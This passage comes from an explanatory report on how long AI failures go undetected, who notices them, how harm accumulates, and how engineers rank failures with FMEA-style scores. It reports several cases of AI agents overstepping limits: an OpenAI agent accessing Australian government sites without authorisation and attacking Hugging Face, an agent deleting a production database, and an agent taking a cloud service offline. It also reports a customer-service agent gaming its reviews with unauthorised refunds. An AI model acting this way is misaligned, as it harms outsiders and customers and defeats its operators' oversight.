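Users began to report worse answers in early August. Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from the complaints it normally receives. It opened an investigation only in late August, after the reports had become more frequent and persistent. Its evaluations had not shown the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, so the engineers depended on examples that users sent.

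It was hard to see a pattern in the complaints because customers' experiences differed so much. Once the system had sent a customer's message to the wrong kind of server, it was likely to send their next messages there too, so one person could get poor answers all afternoon while a colleague asking similar questions noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

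On 29 August a change began to send more requests to the wrong servers, and negative reports rose sharply that day. The formula for the insurer's complaints helps explain the timing. If complaints increase in proportion to the share of requests affected, a rise in that share from 0.8% to 16% multiplies s by 20 and shortens the wait by a factor of 400. Even a much smaller rise would have made the complaints stand out. Engineers still did not connect the increase with the change straight away, because the change seemed routine.

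Anthropic does not give the day it recognised each fault. It probably detected the fault that began on 5 August between three weeks later, when the investigation opened, and 30 days later, when the first fix went out. Anthropic also does not report the number of complaints, so nobody outside the company can check how early a better count would have revealed the problem. In Opus 4 and 4.1, by contrast, a fault affected answers for only 56.5 hours (Willison, 2025, *Anthropic status*), so customers of the same company can be exposed to a fault for anywhere from about two days to a month.

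### Teams: wrong counts and lost time

Staff who work with a system see its output all day, so they often notice wrong answers. They find it much harder to notice how it affects their own working time, because they can't do the same task twice, once with AI and once without.

In 2025, METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked 16 experienced developers to complete a total of 246 tasks on open-source software they knew well. It chose at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, and after finishing the work they believed it had made them about 20% faster. But tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

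The extra time harmed the developers, but they believed they had benefited, so they had no reason to complain. Pooling their opinions would have given the wrong answer. Only the random assignment revealed the loss, because it supplied a comparison the developers could not make themselves.

The result applies to the tools of early 2025 and to developers who already knew their projects well. METR later repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that AI was probably speeding developers up by then. But it considered the new measurements unreliable because many developers avoided submitting tasks they might have to do without AI. The newer result doesn't make people's impressions more reliable, so a team would still need its own comparison.

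The insurer's failure C is similar. Each incomplete summary takes up five minutes of a staff member's time, but the delay is hard to notice because some claims take much longer than others anyway. A clerk who searches for a missing document sees a problem with one file, and may still think the summaries save time overall. They might be right, in which case the failure only reduces the time saved.

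Wrong output is easier to see. In September 2025 Starbucks announced an AI tool to count milk, syrups and other ingredients in its coffee shops. It dropped the tool after nine months, following reports of inaccuracies, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment*. The tool miscounted stock and slowed the baristas. They could recognise a wrong count by looking at the shelf, while METR's developers had no similar way to check.

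It is less clear how quickly Starbucks learned about the errors, or how much they influenced its decision to return to manual counting. The Miami Herald reported that an internal newsletter dated 18 May 2026 announced the change. Starbucks said it wanted to standardise how shops count their stock. The nine months are therefore how long the tool was in use, and detection may have taken only days.

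Sometimes a team's mistake quickly becomes obvious to everyone. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon attributed an incident on its retail site to an engineer following inaccurate advice that an AI agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Fortune also reports that the account in internal documents differs from Amazon's. On either account, an outage drew attention to the problem. If the same bad advice had led to slightly wrong prices instead, it could have gone unnoticed for months.

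### Regulators: errors in reports from banks

A regulator mostly sees the figures that firms send it. If a system leaves out some complaints, as in failure D, the return still arrives on time with a total in every box. The regulator can't see the error to raise it, and the lower number of complaints looks like an improvement.

Such errors can last for years, as they did in the transaction reports that two banks sent to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The FCA uses these reports to look for insider dealing and market manipulation. The software involved was ordinary automation, not AI. In March 2019 the FCA fined UBS £27.6 million for 135.8 million reporting errors and Goldman Sachs International £34.3 million for 220.2 million. Both sets of errors had built up over about nine and a half years. They included transactions that the banks failed to report accurately or completely, and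 others that they should not have reported at all.

The errors were not necessarily obvious, despite their number. A large bank reports so many transactions that even millions of errors can be a small share, and a report with a wrong detail can look much like a correct one. The FCA criticised how each bank tested whether its reports were complete and accurate. That criticism is reasonable, because a bank can compare a report with its own record of the trade, while the regulator may have only the report.

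Regulators can sometimes find a second source. Suppose the insurer's monthly return shows 40 complaints, but 60 customers contacted the regulator about the insurer that month. The regulator would know something was wrong without seeing the insurer's records. This works only if customers know they can contact the regulator, so a regulator's ability to notice a failure depends partly on the people it harms.

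An AI system could make these errors easier or harder to find. If it drops every complaint from one website form, the gap might stand out in a comparison with earlier months. Dropping only the complaints that customers word unusually might lower the total by a few percent, with no obvious pattern. The FCA cases don't show which is more likely, but they do show that a regulator can receive wrong figures for years even when no advanced technology is involved.

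### The organisation: refunds and unwanted drinks

An organisation that loses money through its own system has more information than any other party, including its bank statements, stock records and the system's logs. It also doesn't need to persuade anyone else to investigate. One might therefore expect it to notice its losses quickly.

Two anecdotes from 2026 suggest that it doesn't always do so. Barbara Booth reported them for CNBC, and Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe* summarises them. At a drinks manufacturer, an AI system did not recognise the company's holiday labels, and the company produced too many cans. At another firm, an AI customer-service agent granted unauthorised refunds to get good reviews. The accounts do not name the firms, so nobody can check the sums, the dates or how people discovered the failures. They illustrate such losses but can't show how common they are.

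Customers who receive too much money rarely complain, so an important source of warnings disappears. This probably applies beyond the refund case. The failure also improved the reviews the agent was pursuing, so a manager who watched only the reviews would have thought the agent was doing well, while the cost appeared in the accounts. The surplus cans were easier to notice because somebody had to store them.

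The insurer's failure E also pays customers too much, yet the insurer detects it in 30 days, compared with 180 for failure B. Both failures show up in the insurer's accounts, because E raises total payouts and B lowers them, but a finance department has much more reason to investigate unexpected costs than unexpected savings. The insurer's figures are invented, but Michigan's agency had a similar incentive not to investigate, since false accusations of fraud brought in fines and repayments.

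To notice a failure, an organisation needs both access to the data and somebody with a reason to look at it. That reason is weaker when the failure benefits the organisation.

### Outsiders: an AI agent and an Australian Medicare website

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model, and had given it a question about public spending on medicines. OpenAI later acknowledged in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed Australian government websites in ways they were not authorised to. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the website, was an outsider because it did not use the agent and had no reason to know it existed.

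*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) sets out an unusually precise timeline from documents that the government presented to parliament in November 2026. Dates are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gains access to the website | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
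| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the weakness exists | 88 |

Other reports give the date of access as 18 June, which was still the date in the United States.

Services Australia did not itself discover the access. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it. OpenAI found it only because an attack by its agents on the company Hugging Face in July had prompted a review of billions of earlier training and evaluation runs.

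The time to detection depends on who needs to act. OpenAI could investigate its own model after 54 days, but only Services Australia could repair the website, and the agency didn't learn about the problem for another month. OpenAI emailed its warning to an address for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message during a daily check about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email.

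Even then, the Australians relied on OpenAI for much of what they knew. In its first email, the company reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords. But a later company statement, quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. The statement also covered activity involving three other public bodies. For one of these, the Victorian Department of Health, OpenAI could not tell whether the information should have been accessible, because that depended on the department's own rules. The deputy prime minister had earlier described the contacts with these three bodies as apparently normal, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

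The harm seems to have been limited. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, and the government described the impact as relatively minor. The access was hard to notice partly because no patient lost money and no service stopped working.

### When the link fails

The same class of party can notice one failure within days and another only after years. In August 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to set grades for A-levels, the exams that decide most university places, because the exams had been cancelled during the pandemic. The model lowered about 39% of the grades teachers had proposed. Students received their results on 13 August, and the government abandoned the model's grades on 17 August after widespread protests.

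The students were individuals subject to a decision, like the people MiDAS accused, but they were much better placed to act together. They received their results on the same day, many could find out what their teachers had proposed, and schools could see what had happened to whole classes. MiDAS sent its accusations over almost two years, to people who mostly didn't know each other. The insurer's customers in failure B are more like the people MiDAS accused, because ten strangers a day each receive a separate letter.

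Outsiders can also notice harm quickly. Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that it had been attacked between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were the likely attackers, according to its technical report on the incident. Hugging Face therefore recognised the harm before OpenAI did, whereas Services Australia needed OpenAI to tell it. Both organisations were outsiders to OpenAI, so the difference must come from something else, such as the scale of the attack or how closely each organisation watched its systems.

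There is also a case for looking at how an organisation sets up its AI system before asking whom the system harms. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 695 incidents involving deployed AI agents from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. They argue that what people can know, see, stop and undo when an agent fails depends critically on how much work the agent does between one person's involvement and the next.

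When Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for a journalist, he could close the window. When an agent deleted a company founder's production database, he found out only afterward. An Amazon agent reportedly took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The people who lost the service had never used the agent, but anyone trying to use the service would notice an outage that long.

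Who can notice failure B depends partly on whether the insurer has a clerk approve each rejection. If it does, its staff have a chance to notice the failure, even though the customers bear the harm. However, a clerk who approves 200 rejections a day may stop reading them closely. If the assistant sends the letters by itself, the customers may be the only people who see individual decisions. The same failure could therefore last a week under one arrangement and six months under the other.

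The incidents in Wang and colleagues' collection can't show how much of the difference comes from the arrangement and how much from the affected party. The researchers divided autonomy into only two levels because public reports seldom give enough detail for more. They also checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records their search had left out and found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search missed about 228 incidents, or a quarter of the total. None of the 23 required a new category, which supports the categories but not any precise rates.

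The six main cases are also too few and too different to estimate an average time to detection for each party. People eventually discovered all of them, and several became public because they were unusually large or embarrassing. A fair comparison would need many failures of similar size with known start dates, and a record of what each harmed party could see. Until someone collects these data, knowing who was affected is best used as a prompt to ask about signals and complaints. The cases and reasoning above suggest the discovery channels in the table below, and the last column gives the evidence for each.

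| Affected party | What it can usually see | Likely discovery channel | Time to detection in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals subject to a decision | Their own decision, but seldom other people's | Appeals, journalists and audits | MiDAS: up to 22 months |
| Customers | Worse service than before | Complaints that somebody counts | Claude: about three to four weeks for the longest fault |
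| Teams working with the system | Wrong output, but seldom lost time | Staff reports for wrong output, and a controlled comparison for lost time | METR: developers did not notice the lost time; Starbucks: unknown, with the tool in use for nine months |
| Regulators | The figures that a firm submits | A check against a second source | FCA: not established, with errors continuing for about nine and a half years |
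| The organisation | Its own accounts, stock and logs | A review of unexpected costs | Refunds and drinks: unknown |
| Outsiders | Often nothing, unless the harm disrupts them | Their own monitoring, or a warning from the firm that runs the system | Medicare website: 54 days for OpenAI, and 84 to 88 for Services Australia |

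## How harm grows while a failure goes unnoticed

The cost of discovering a failure late depends on what each extra day adds. In the simplest case, every day adds the same harm:

Total harm = cases affected per day × harm per case × duration in days

**Total harm for each of the insurer's failures**

| Entry | Cases per day | Harm per case | Duration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: crash on photographs | 400 | €20 | 1 day | €8,000 |
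| B: valid claims rejected | 10 | €800 | 185 days | €1,480,000 |
| C: documents omitted | 200 | 5 minutes, or about €3.33 | 95 days | about €63,000 |
| D: complaints undercounted | Unknown | No figure in money | 12 months | No total |
| E: claims overpaid | 20 | €150 | 32 days | €96,000 |

A and B cause the same daily harm, but B lasts 185 times as long, so its total harm is 185 times as large. A loud failure that lasted one day would have to cause more than €1.48 million in harm to exceed B's total. Even if it stalled all 2,000 of that day's claims, it would have to cost each customer more than €740, compared with €20 for a day's delay in A.

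Almost all of B's harm happens before anyone recognises the failure. Customers lose €1.44 million in the 180 days before detection and €40,000 during the five days of repair. If the engineers worked twice as fast, customers would lose €20,000 less.

Reliability engineers use a similar calculation. *Know thy enemy* describes how Brown's team at Google estimates the yearly loss from each risk to a customer's service. The team adds the time to detect a failure to the time to repair it, then multiplies the sum by the number of failures a year and the share of users affected. A failure that happens five times a year, takes an hour to detect and repair, and affects 20% of users therefore causes a loss of 60 minutes a year.

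That result is in minutes of lost service, which suits a website but not the insurer. A affects 20% of claims for one day, and B affects 0.5% of them for 185 days, so measured in lost service, one occurrence of B is less than five times as bad as one of A. This calculation treats a €20 delay and an €800 loss as equal, so the insurer needs the harm per case to see the full difference.

Brown warns that the results are only as accurate as the estimates behind them, which often come from intuition. He recommends aiming for the right order of magnitude. B's total is 15 times E's, so it would still exceed E's if one of B's estimates were ten times too large. The totals for C and E are close enough that a modest error could reverse their order.

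### When the daily harm changes

Daily harm may fall as people adapt. In failure C, for instance, staff might learn which documents the summaries tend to omit and find them faster. If this reduced the lost time by 2% a day, the total over 95 days would be about €28,000 instead of €63,000. The total would stay below about €33,000 however long the failure continued.

Daily harm can also compound. If it grows by a fraction g each day, the total over T days is:

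Total harm = first day's harm × ((1 + g)^T − 1) ÷ g

If B's daily harm grew by 1% a day, the total over 185 days would be about €4.2 million, almost three times the constant-rate figure. Customers would lose about €50,000 on the last day. Detecting and ending the failure 30 days sooner would save €1.3 million, compared with €240,000 at a constant rate.

However, growth may make a failure easier to notice, so compounding is most dangerous when it affects something that nobody measures. If B grew through additional wrong rejections, there would be about 39 a day by day 137, three times the usual chance variation in the daily total. Somebody would probably notice this on an ordinary chart, and with five days of repair the harm would come to about €2.5 million. But if the assistant still rejected ten valid claims a day while the average loss rose from €800 to about €5,000, the growth would not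 show in the number of rejections.

Harm may instead jump at a threshold. A customer who is waiting for €800 might borrow the money for two months, then lose the car she needs for work when the loan falls due. A deadline can create a threshold for many people at once. Suppose the insurer's customers have 90 days to appeal. If the insurer recognises failure B on day 90, everyone affected can still appeal. By day 180, the first 900 customers have lost that right, and they will recover their combined €720,000 only if the insurer chooses to pay. Some people whom Michigan's MiDAS system accused of fraud also lost their chance to appeal.

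*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how errors too small to trigger an alarm add up until their sum is large enough to detect. The alarm therefore comes only after much of the harm has accumulated. The paper claims that every silent failure it observed follows this pattern, but the pattern isn't universal. In Wu's personal assistant, a daily job failed completely from the first day because the operators had forgotten to schedule it.

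The same paper also tested what happens when several programs work on shared data without protection. Two programs corrupted the data in 0.46% of trials in one scenario, and ten programs corrupted it in 98.46% of trials in another. The scenarios involved different operations, so the gap can't be due only to the number of programs. Even so, a fault that does little harm in a small trial may not stay minor as more people use the system.

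### How errors build on earlier errors

Harm can compound when wrong outputs are reused as data. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) finds that retraining a model on data that includes its own past outputs can make it more useful while also amplifying its biases. This amplification depends on whether the model's outputs keep the proportions in its training data. In experiments with images and text, models that chose among possible answers roughly in proportion to their frequency were often more stable.

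Suppose the insurer receives 16 valid claims for storm damage each day and the assistant wrongly rejects ten of them. The insurer then trains a new version on these decisions. If the new version always chooses the most common outcome, it will reject all 16. The daily harm will rise from €8,000 to €12,800 and then level off, because there are no more storm claims to reject. If the new version instead rejects the same proportion of claims as before, it will continue to reject ten a day.

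Feedback doesn't always make errors grow. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, 2024) models the whole cycle of collecting data, training a model and giving its predictions to users, and proves that the long-run result differs between positive and negative feedback. The insurer would therefore have to find out which kind its own system has.

Reusing a model's output can cause further errors even without retraining. Wu lists several causes of false reports in his assistant, including summaries from earlier days that the software gave to the model without marking their source. A mistake in Monday's summary can then look like an established fact on Tuesday. Wu divides the causes of nearly every incident into a trigger that starts the failure, an amplifier that spreads it and a concealer that hides it. Total harm grows because the amplifier increases the harm done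 each day and the concealer makes the failure last longer.

People and institutions can also base new decisions on wrong ones, as the British Post Office did when it prosecuted people over shortfalls that its Horizon system had falsely reported. Bajaj notes that the errors went undetected for years. An accountant can correct a wrong balance in minutes, and a court can overturn a conviction and award compensation, but neither can restore the years someone spent in prison or out of work.

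The insurer could do similar damage on a smaller scale. If it records each rejection in the customer's file as an unfounded claim, the assistant may be more likely to reject that customer's next claim, and the insurer may raise the customer's premium. To undo one wrong rejection after six months, the insurer would have to find and reverse every later decision that relied on it.

Repair also requires evidence, which organisations often routinely delete. Suppose the insurer keeps customers' uploaded documents for 90 days. When it recognises failure B on day 180, it no longer has the documents for the first 18,000 rejections, about 900 of which were wrong. It could write to all 18,000 customers, but some will have moved or thrown away their receipts. If it had found the failure within 90 days, it could have checked every file.

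### Evidence from fraud and data breaches

Studies of AI failures rarely record both how long a failure lasted and how much harm it caused, so the best evidence comes from other fields. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organisation they worked for. The median fraud lasted 12 months.

| Duration of fraud | Share of cases | Median loss | Approximate loss per month |
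|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | 33% | $40,000 | $13,000 |
| 7–12 months | 23% | $100,000 | $11,000 |
| 13–18 months | 9% | $150,000 | $10,000 |
| 19–24 months | 13% | $168,000 | $8,000 |
| 25–36 months | 9% | $250,000 | $8,000 |
| 37–48 months | 4% | $429,000 | $10,000 |
| 49–60 months | 4% | $800,000 | $15,000 |
| Over 60 months | 5% | $1,115,000 | Not calculated |

The last column, which is not in ACFE's report, divides each median loss by the midpoint of its duration range. Longer frauds cost much more, but the loss per month doesn't rise steadily. This looks more like harm growing at a constant rate than compounding, at least over the first four years. But each row contains different frauds, so the table can't show how any single fraud developed.

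ACFE writes that each additional month a fraud went undetected resulted in $9,400 more in losses. The data don't show that the extra time caused the extra losses, because frauds that last longer also differ in other ways. Frauds by one person and frauds by three or more people both had a median duration of 12 months, but their median losses were $55,000 and $324,000, a difference that duration can't explain.

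Frauds by owners and executives had a median loss 9.5 times that of frauds by ordinary employees ($475,000 against $50,000), but lasted only about three times as long (23 months against eight). The rest of the gap arises because owners and executives took money faster. Executives can authorise larger payments and are probably better able to hide them, so many of the longest frauds were probably large from the start. Finding such a fraud sooner would still reduce the loss, but not to that of a typical short fraud.

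The sample is also selective. ACFE asked each investigator to describe the largest case they had recently completed, provided they were reasonably sure who was responsible. The figures therefore leave out undetected frauds and many small ones. In 56% of cases, the organisation recovered none of its losses, but that figure covers frauds of every length, so it doesn't show that delay prevented recovery.

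Data breaches show a weaker relationship between time and cost. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives an average cost of $4.32 million for breaches that organisations identified and contained within 200 days. Breaches that took longer cost an average of $5.65 million, 31% more. The mean duration was 247 days, which SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) divides into 183 days to identify the breach and 64 to contain it.

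IBM has a commercial interest in these results, though that doesn't make them wrong. It sells security products, so it benefits if readers conclude that slow detection is expensive. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) advertises several of these products below an account of the findings. According to IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), the Ponemon Institute, a research organisation, conducted the study of 602 organisations, while IBM sponsored it and analysed the data.

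IBM also expresses the average cost of $4.99 million as $1,100 an hour, which is roughly the cost spread over the 183 days before identification. Spread over all 247 days, it would be about $840 an hour. Either figure could mislead, because part of the cost probably depends little on time. An organisation has to notify people and may lose customers even after a short breach.

SecureWorld attributes the difference in cost between shorter and longer breaches almost entirely to how fast organisations responded, but complexity could explain some of it. Baker Donelson reports that breaches of data stored in several locations took the longest, at 256 days. Such breaches may cost more to investigate even when they are found quickly. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* acknowledges that the study omitted some variables and that its sample was not scientific, so nobody can calculate a margin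 of error. The 2026 study probably has the same limitations.

A better test would compare failures that were found early or late by chance, for example because a random audit reached some of them first. The insurer can tell without such a test that delay makes failure B worse, because ten more customers lose €800 every day. But it needs better evidence to predict how much harm earlier detection would prevent for failures whose daily harm it hasn't measured.

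### What a total in euros leaves out

Failure D has no total because there is no agreed way to put a monetary value on misleading a regulator. ACFE faces a similar problem with false financial statements, which cause losses to many different parties, so it asks investigators for the size of the misstatement instead. The insurer could similarly count the complaints missing from its returns. If each monthly return left out 20, 240 would be missing after a year. This count measures how wrong the returns were, but the harm also depends on what the regulator would have done with the right figures.

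Totals can also hide who pays. B costs customers €1.48 million and E costs the insurer €96,000, but B looks like a saving in the insurer's own accounts, so the two failures together appear as a gain of nearly €1.4 million. Even a correct total counts every euro equally, though an €800 loss could leave one customer unable to pay the rent and barely affect another. IBM's breach figures count costs to the organisation but not losses to the people whose data was stolen.

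A sudden disaster can do more harm than a failure that continues for a long time. Suppose the assistant published the medical records of 100,000 customers for an hour. Even at €15 per person, the harm would exceed B's total. That figure would also be a poor measure of the harm, because nobody can make those records private again. Many people would refuse to put any price on deaths and serious injuries.

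Google's *Lessons Learned from Other Industries* describes how engineers design nuclear plants to shut down before a serious accident can happen. An outage can cost millions a day, but operators accept the lost revenue because an accident could harm workers and the surrounding community.

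## Ordering failures for attention: the competing methods

An organisation with a long failure register can't investigate every entry at once, and it often has to choose where to start before anyone knows how much harm each failure has done. Engineers therefore score and rank the failures. All the main methods rank failures by how bad they would be, and most also factor in how often they happen. The methods differ in whether they rank a failure higher for being hard to detect.

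### The risk priority number

The risk priority number (RPN) comes from failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) dates FMEA to a US military standard from 1949. Ford brought the method to the car industry in the 1970s. In the procedure that Shefa and Topcu describe, a team studying the insurer's failure B would trace a wrong rejection from a possible cause, such as a misread policy clause, to its effects on the customer and the firm. The team would then score severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three scores to get the RPN, which ranges from 1 to 1,000. It would propose actions for the failures with the highest RPNs first.

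The reason for including detection comes from manufacturing, where a defective part harms no customer if an inspector finds it before shipment. The detection score there represents the chance that a defect escapes. When an AI system already serves customers, a wrong decision has usually reached someone before anybody checks it, and late detection increases the number of people harmed. Counting detection makes sense in both settings, but the score measures something different in each.

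### Scoring the insurer's register

The insurer bases severity on the harm in a single case, occurrence on the number of cases a day, and detection on how long the failure is likely to run before someone recognises it. Failure D has no monetary figure, so its severity and occurrence scores are judgements.

**The insurer's register, scored**

| Entry | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Severity × occurrence | RPN | Total harm |
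|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: crash on photographs | 4 | 8 | 1 | 32 | 32 | €8,000 |
| B: valid claims rejected | 7 | 5 | 9 | 35 | 315 | €1,480,000 |
| C: documents omitted | 3 | 7 | 7 | 21 | 147 | about €63,000 |
| D: complaints undercounted | 6 | 6 | 9 | 36 | 324 | No total |
| E: claims overpaid | 5 | 6 | 4 | 30 | 120 | €96,000 |

The order is D, B, A, E, C when the score leaves out detection, and D, B, C, E, A when it includes it. A falls from third to last because an alarm reveals it within the hour, and C takes its place because it ran for 90 days before anyone recognised it. Including detection also separates A from B, which otherwise have almost the same score (32 and 35) even though B did 185 times as much harm.

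The RPN ranks C above E, but E did about 50% more harm in total. The scales cause this error by compressing some differences much more than others. One overpayment costs 45 times as much as five minutes of a clerk's time, but the severity scores are only 5 and 3. C affects ten times as many cases a day, and the occurrence scores are 7 and 6. C also took three times as long to detect, and the detection scores are 7 and 4. The threefold difference in time therefore affects the RPN slightly more than the 45-fold difference in cost.

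The insurer shouldn't give much weight to the order of C and E anyway. If it scored E's detection as 5 instead of 4, which would be just as reasonable for a failure that took 30 days to find, E's RPN would be 150 and E would move ahead of C.

### Action priority

The car industry has gradually moved away from the RPN. The Automotive Industry Action Group, a North American trade body, suggested in its manual for machinery that teams should not use the RPN as their main measure of risk (AIAG, 2012). It also recommended against thresholds, which require a team to act on every failure with an RPN above a certain number.

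German carmakers followed a different manual, issued by their trade body, the VDA, so suppliers to both markets had to prepare separate analyses. In 2019 AIAG and the VDA published a joint handbook. AIAG (2019) announced that the handbook replaced the RPN with tables of "action priority", a change that VDA QMC's *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (2023) also describes. SAE International added action priority to its FMEA standard in 2021, though Barsalou notes that the standard still allows the RPN.

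A team using action priority gives the same three scores but looks up the combination in a table instead of multiplying. The table gives most weight to severity, less to occurrence and least to detection. The result is one of three levels:

- High: the team must act, or document why the existing controls are enough.
- Medium: the team should do one or the other.
- Low: the team may act if it wants to.

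Barsalou compares a failure that threatens someone's life but is easy to detect (severity 10, occurrence 6, detection 2) with one whose effects are barely noticeable but that has almost no check (2, 6, 10). Both have an RPN of 120, but the table rates the first High and the second Low.

For the insurer, the table rates B as High priority, A, D and E as Medium, and C as Low. Detection still affects the priority of some entries. B would fall to Medium if its detection score improved from 9 to 6, while C would be Low at any detection score. D would stay Medium at any detection score from 2 to 10, but one more point of severity would make it High.

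This result has one clear advantage over the RPN, because B comes first and the minor failure C comes last. However, three of the five entries share a level, and the table doesn't rank them for examination. The three include A, which cost customers €8,000, and E, which cost the insurer twelve times as much.

Barsalou also tested whether action priority reduces the number of failures that need action. He simulated 10,000 combinations of scores and used an RPN of 100 as the threshold for acting, though he noted that real analyses should not use such a threshold. Under the RPN, 5,141 combinations needed action, while 3,199 had a High action priority. When he included Medium priorities, the number needing action was about the same under both methods.

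The number of actions falls only if a team ignores the Medium level, and the size of the reduction depends on the RPN threshold, since a higher one would also reduce the number of actions under the RPN. There are only 1,000 possible combinations of scores, of which the handbook's table labels 318 High, so a simulation that draws them evenly mostly counts the table's cells. Scores in a real register would be less evenly spread. The simulation is more useful for showing where the methods disagree, though it doesn't show which one prevents more harm. It produced 625 combinations with a Low priority but an RPN of at least 100, and 249 with a High priority but an RPN below 100.

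### Ranking by severity and probability

Many safety standards have no detection score. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* traces many product risk standards to ISO/IEC Guide 51, which, like the EU's AI Act, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, uses the same two factors, as does MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety, which sorts severity into four levels from catastrophic to negligible. Functional hazard analysis, which Shefa and Topcu compare with FMEA, also ranks hazards by severity and likelihood.

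Guide 51 uses the probability of harm, which is lower than the probability of failure if somebody catches some failures in time. If the assistant makes a mistake on 1% of claims and a clerk catches half the mistakes before the letters go out, the probability of harm is 0.5%. That figure already includes the effect of the clerk's checks, so a separate detection score would count them twice.

The argument is weaker for failures that people detect only after the harm has begun. Each customer's chance of a wrongful rejection is the same on the first day of failure B as on the hundredth, but the number of customers who have lost money grows. A team that rates the probability and severity of a single case will miss this growth, so it has to estimate the harm over the whole time the failure is likely to run.

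Another reason to leave detection out is that a check may not work as well as people think. In *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number Scores?*, Durivage gives an example with scores from 1 to 5. A failure with severity 4, occurrence 3 and detection 3 has an RPN of 36, which is "undesirable" in his example table but allowed if nobody can reduce the risk further. The same failure is unacceptable in a second table based only on severity and occurrence. An excellent check (a detection score of 1) would lower the RPN to 12, in the lowest band, but the failure would still be unacceptable in the second table.

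The right table depends on how far the team can trust the check. In Wu's system, 67 automatic checks recorded passes for months without testing anything, so a low detection score would have been badly wrong. But a ranking that omits detection stays the same even when detection really improves. If the insurer began auditing rejected claims and B's detection score fell from 9 to 4, its RPN would fall from 315 to 140 and its action priority from High to Medium, while severity times occurrence would still be 35.

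### Treating hidden failures separately

Reliability-centred maintenance, which grew out of airline maintenance in the 1960s and 1970s, sorts failures by detectability before ranking them. The analyst first asks whether the operating crew would notice the failure during their normal duties. If so, the analyst considers its effects on safety, operations and cost. A failure the crew wouldn't notice is called "hidden", and if it can't be prevented, the usual remedy is a scheduled test to find it.

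For the insurer, A would be evident and the other four hidden. The method doesn't multiply the detection score by anything, so C can't rank above a serious failure just because it is hard to see. But it gives no rule for dividing effort between hidden and evident failures, and the insurer would still have to decide whether B or D comes first.

The functional-safety standard IEC 61508 also counts separately the dangerous failures that automatic tests miss, because these can leave equipment broken until the next manual test. If they occur at a low rate λ_DU and a manual test every T hours finds all of them, a failure is equally likely to start at any point between tests. It therefore lasts T ÷ 2 hours on average, which gives:

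Average chance that the equipment is broken when needed ≈ λ_DU × T ÷ 2

The valve has ten dangerous failures per million hours, and its automatic tests miss one of them. If it is also tested manually once a year (every 8,760 hours), it has about a 0.4% chance of being broken when someone needs it. Without the automatic tests, the chance would be about 4.4%. Automatic detection therefore lowers the chance by a factor of ten, and no one has to choose a detection score to account for it.

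The formula needs failure rates that nobody has for most AI systems. It also concerns equipment whose failure does no harm until an emergency, whereas failure B costs ten people money every day. The insurer's claims reviewers are more like the valve. If they stop reading files carefully, no customer loses anything until the assistant makes a mistake and nobody catches it.

### Multiplying scores that show only an order

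A common objection to the RPN is that it multiplies scores that show only an order. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. If the insurer used a slightly different scale and gave B a severity of 8 instead of 7, the five failures would stay in the same order of severity, but B's RPN would rise to 360 and overtake D's.

The products are also unevenly spread. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can be an RPN, and many of them can come from very different combinations of ratings, so a gap of nine points, such as the one between D and B, has no fixed meaning.

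Defenders of the RPN can reply that it only needs to give a rough order. Barsalou notes that an FMEA can have hundreds of entries, and a team with that many needs some way to choose where to start. The team can check a ranking by combining the scores differently and seeing what changes. For example, if each extra point stands for roughly the same multiple of harm, it makes more sense to add the scores than to multiply them. The insurer's sums are 21 for both B and D, 17 for C, 15 for E and 13 for A. The order is the same as before except that B and D now tie, which suggests that the insurer can rely on those two coming first but not on which of them leads.

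The action priority table avoids multiplication but has a similar problem at its boundaries. D becomes High if its severity rises from 6 to 7, while a rise from 5 to 6 would not change its priority. People who want to avoid extra work therefore have a reason to rate it 6 rather than 7.

The most direct answer is to use real quantities where they exist. The insurer knows the cases per day, the harm per case and the duration for four of its five failures, so it can rank those four by total harm and use scores only for the fifth, D. Scores are more useful for failures that haven't happened yet, since nobody has measured them.

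### Counting detection twice

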